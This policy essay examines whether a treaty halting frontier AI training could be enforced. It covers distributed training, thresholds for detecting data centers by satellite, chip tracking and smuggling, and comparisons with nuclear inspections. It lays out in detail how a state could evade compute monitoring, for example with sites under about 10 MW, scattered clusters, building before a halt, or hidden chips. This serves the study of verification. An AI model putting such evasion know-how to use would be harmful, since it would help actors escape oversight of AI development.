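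Epoch AI's doubt applies less to a state, which could buy or seize chips instead of recruiting volunteers. But spreading the chips out would still make training less efficient. In experiments, moving from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a third. If that pattern held, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data center to get the same result. A state would then need more chips, more power or more time, any of which would make it easier to catch.

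### Catching many small sites

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes this threat seriously in its proposed international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, only about twice the size of *Covenant-72B*'s run, and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size uses about as much electricity as two dozen American homes, so satellites would not help find it.

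MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) identifies a weakness in the proposal. The proposal already prohibited linking small clusters to train a large model, but if inspectors found one cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger operation. MIRI now wants owners to also register clusters with a lot of memory. Without that memory, each site could hold only a smaller model, and a violator would need about five times as many sites. MIRI says this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model.

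*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the full study behind the post, gives a smaller figure of about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It uses a simulation to estimate what a violator could do with small, unregistered clusters. The violator would need less than $2 million of hardware to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, but $3.8 billion and about 4,700 sites to reach 10²⁶.

The larger result is less alarming than it sounds because each site has so little memory that the simulated model is too small for the amount of training it gets. Rahman adjusts for this and estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model about as good as one from a conventional run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the estimate for GPT-4. The adjusted figure still involves a lot of guesswork, since the experiments behind the simulation used no more than 16 copies of a model.

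MIRI's other suggestions are to bring existing chips under monitoring when an agreement begins, reward whistleblowers, and let the United States and China demand inspections at short notice. The post expects a violator to need tens of thousands of sites, all with visiting technicians, and concludes that keeping the network secret would be highly unlikely to work. Rahman is more cautious about states, as these ratings show:

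| Measure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

No measure gets a high rating against a state. Whistleblower programs do particularly badly, because one country can't easily reach or protect insiders in another. Rahman expects the measures to work better together, since a larger network means more purchases, more staff and more places to inspect. Finding one site could also lead inspectors to the others, although newer training methods allow training to continue after some sites are lost.

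A few dozen sites of several megawatts each might suit a state best, but neither study examines this arrangement. The sites would be much smaller than the plants in Epoch AI's example, yet large enough to avoid most of the memory problem in Rahman's simulation. They would also need far fewer technicians than thousands of tiny clusters. However, each site would still contain thousands of AI chips, which the state would have to obtain without leaving evidence.

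## What the dispute turns on: site size, searching without a tip, and time

Splitting the work among sites of several megawatts would help a state hide its computing only if satellites can't detect data centers below about 10 MW. Much of the debate depends on that figure, but there is little evidence for it.

### How small a site satellites can find

The figure comes from a single test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range.

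Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites the sample included, and a perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence. If the program found all of 30 large sites, for example, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. They also don't say how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers. They acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

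Data centers below 10 MW should also be harder to identify because their cooling equipment looks more ordinary. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside one that small would look odd. At 1 MW, operators tend to use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 0.1 MW, the whole site fits in a 12-meter container, with cooling units much like ordinary air conditioners.

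This argument assumes that the data center is in a small building of its own. The same equipment would be much less conspicuous at a very large building, since 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.

How much the 10 MW limit matters depends on the compute threshold. At the 1,000 watts per chip that Koopmanschap and Barten allow, a 10 MW site could run 10,000 H100s. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 40% of its full speed, so together they perform about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day. On the same assumptions, the table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach four possible thresholds.

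| H100s | Power | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |

Existing proposals cover almost this whole range. MIRI would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban them above 10²⁵, and separate proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre set the limit at 10²⁷. A site too small for satellites to find would need most of a decade to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so satellites could do much of the detection under that limit. If the limit were 10²⁴, a 1 MW site could break it in a month, and satellites would be nearly useless for finding that site.

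The two more lenient proposals also limit computing speed. Miotti's limit is 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s at full speed, and Aguirre's is 10²⁰, or about 100,000. The range in which Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site runs between the same two sizes.

These times will shrink as chips improve. Google's Omaha campus is a good example because each building has an estimated 79 MW of IT power, but the buildings opened or will open in different years. The table divides that power by the computing capacity Epoch AI estimates each building adds.

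| Omaha building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents added | Watts of IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 1,980 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1,650 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 710 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 260 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 200 |

The average across the campus would fall from about 1,200 watts now to 440 in 2028. As of May 2026, Google had not begun to build the last two buildings, so their figures are guesses about future chips. But if Epoch AI is right about the fifth building, 10 MW of IT power would by then support about 50,000 H100-equivalents. A site that size would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in two months and 10²⁷ in about 19 months, whereas a 10 MW site today would need 8 years to reach 10²⁷. A threshold that could be policed by satellite in 2026 might no longer be enforceable that way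 two years later, provided that a violator could still get the newest chips.

### Searching without a tip

Even a large site is easy to recognize only once someone looks at the right image. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, divides the search for secret nuclear plants into two steps. Someone first has to find evidence that points to a place or a state, and inspectors then have to confirm or dismiss the suspicion. The first step needs methods cheap enough to use everywhere, even if they raise many false alarms, while the second can use slower, more reliable ones.

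The Federation of American Scientists considers optical imagery poorly suited to finding a site without a tip. It warns that data center buildings may look too generic to identify unless analysts already know where they are, and that a nearby substation may serve a different facility. It describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual at present", partly because a program would need many example images to learn from.

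Clymer's program found every large site in its sample, but without a false-alarm rate, that result doesn't show whether the program would be useful for searching a country. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings worth checking, five of which are secret data centers. A program that found all five but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 1,000 false leads. If it wrongly flagged one building in 10,000, it would produce about ten.

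Sorting through the images is harder than paying for them. The Federation puts the cheapest commercial images at about $15 per square kilometer. At that price, a complete set of images of China would cost around $140 million, which a government could afford, and governments with their own satellites wouldn't need to buy most of them.

Epoch AI's data center hub is the largest public attempt to locate the world's AI computing. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the hub covered 46% of it, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Most of the rest is probably unlisted rather than hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out any that opened before 2024. Many data centers below 100 MW are missing because nobody has added them yet.

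The hub is also a weak test of searching without a tip, because Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media posts or other databases before it turns to images. In one exception, its staff were looking for one of Meta's sites in New Albany, Ohio, and came across new Amazon and Microsoft data centers nearby. That shows that analysts can recognize sites they weren't looking for, though in an area where they already expected to find data centers.

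An agreement that required members to declare every large site would make the search easier by letting analysts cross off the declared sites and treat any others they found as suspicious. At present, being unlisted does not make a data center suspicious, because its owner has no duty to report it.

A blind trial could settle much of this disagreement. Organizers would choose a region where they knew the location of every large data center, withhold the locations, and ask analysts to find the sites from images alone. Counting the missed sites and false leads would give a much better idea of the chances of finding a secret site than another case study of a famous one.

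### Telling AI from other heavy users of power

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably too low because it misses many in China and many that companies run for themselves. Some false leads would be other kinds of buildings that draw steady power on this scale, such as smelters and other heavy industry, chip factories, and some hospital and university campuses. Known cryptocurrency mines in the United States average about 75 MW each, and the largest use up to 500 MW.

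Ordinary data centers are the hardest sites to rule out. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellites are unlikely to be able to distinguish AI data centers from others. Unusually heavy cooling can be a clue, as it was at Huawei's campus in Horinger, but someone may still have to go inside to check.

Inspectors could visit the estimated 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in a year at a rate of about 25 a week. By the same estimate, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, and millions of other American businesses use power on a similar scale. Both data center counts also leave out any data center whose owner calls it something else.

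If the suspected state shared its electricity records, they could help find data centers that satellites can miss. For example, the records could show that a building that looks like a warehouse uses 10 MW around the clock, which would justify a closer look. But they wouldn't cover a site with its own power plant.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Inspectors could also follow new chips from the factory to a declared data center, because few companies make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced designs. If this tracking worked, Koopmanschap and Barten point out, governments would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. A violator would have only the chips it had already hidden, and couldn't benefit from the efficiency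 gains that Epoch AI expects at Omaha.

The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data covering 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and about 3.4 million belonged to small companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million chips. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site.

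That limit isn't very reassuring, because a million chips would be enough for ten of the 100,000-chip sites at the center of the debate, although a single state is unlikely to hold them all. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The owner may be hiding the chips itself if it is a government, or a company that a government can give orders to.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander reports its estimate that the United States and China could together locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly by finding the giant data centers that hold them and tracing the rest through manufacturers' customer records. Alexander wrote part of the group's plan, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of 20.2 million chips, enough for a large secret project. The group accepts this risk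 because it calculates that a project limited to that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two sides can therefore agree on how many chips might stay hidden and still disagree about whether that would cause an agreement to fail.

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips the records can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

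Outside investigators can trace some of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, used Chinese government records to find at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the same price per chip, those shipments would contain around 440 chips, a tiny fraction of Epoch AI's estimate. However, C4ADS was tracing routes rather than trying to count all the chips.

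The comparison with a treaty is imperfect because China had no duty to help enforce American export controls, whereas an agreement could require it to open its own records. But a government that wanted to cheat would have strong reason to leave smuggled chips out of its declaration, and foreign manufacturers' records might show that those chips had gone elsewhere.

Whistleblowers could help, because someone who worked at a hidden site would know where it was. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblower programs and chip tracking could be effective even against small, scattered clusters, where satellites and inspections work poorly. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about small sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer records. A missing shipment or a single informant might still narrow the search from a whole country to one province, which would make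 satellite images much more useful.

### How much warning a government would get

Satellites give less warning than the 18 to 30 months that data centers usually take to build, because an unannounced site may be hard to recognize until its cooling and electrical equipment appear. Google's third building in Omaha took about 20 months to go from foundations to operation. In October 2025, backup generators stood beside it and two of its cooling towers had fans. Epoch AI estimates that it began operating at the end of June 2026. Someone who recognized it only by this equipment would have had about eight months' warning.

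If a site was finished before the halt, there would be no construction left to detect. Archived images would help only if analysts knew where to look or checked all of them. An agreement would probably take a long time to negotiate, so a state that planned to cheat would have time to build first.

Once such a site was ready, the violation could take less than a month, since a hidden site with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar problem with nuclear material. It schedules inspections of declared sites every one, three or twelve months, depending on how soon someone could turn the material there into a weapon. By the same logic, those enforcing an AI agreement would need to act on a tip within weeks. Training runs that last a year or more would leave much more time for someone to disclose them.

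Secret nuclear plants are the closest evidence we have on how long states can hide large facilities. According to Baker, the IAEA's original inspection system focused on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons while under inspection. But in every known case, the state abandoned its program or others discovered it before it produced a weapon.

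Iran's two best-known enrichment plants fit this pattern. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the one at Natanz in August 2002, and the American, British and French governments revealed the one at Fordow in September 2009. Both were still under construction at the time, so building Fordow into a mountain did not keep it secret until it opened.

After the failure in Iraq, governments gave the IAEA stronger powers. In states that accept them, inspectors can ask to visit almost any location. Baker found no known major failure of this stronger system, though an undiscovered plant would not appear in the record. The IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret plants. It relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which use spies, trade records and satellite images, and Baker considers those tips irreplaceable.

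A large AI site should in some ways be easier to find than a centrifuge plant big enough for a weapons program, because a 100 MW data center uses far more electricity and gives off far more heat. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of checking compliance with an AI treaty would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. That argument is about training on thousands of specialized chips and may not hold for much smaller sites.

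Other differences favor the violator. States rarely have a peaceful reason to keep a nuclear plant secret, so finding one is strong evidence of a violation, whereas the world has thousands of innocent data centers. Nuclear work also leaves particles that inspectors can find in samples long after the work stops, but a training run leaves no such residue. Its product is a file that the state can copy and move before inspectors arrive.
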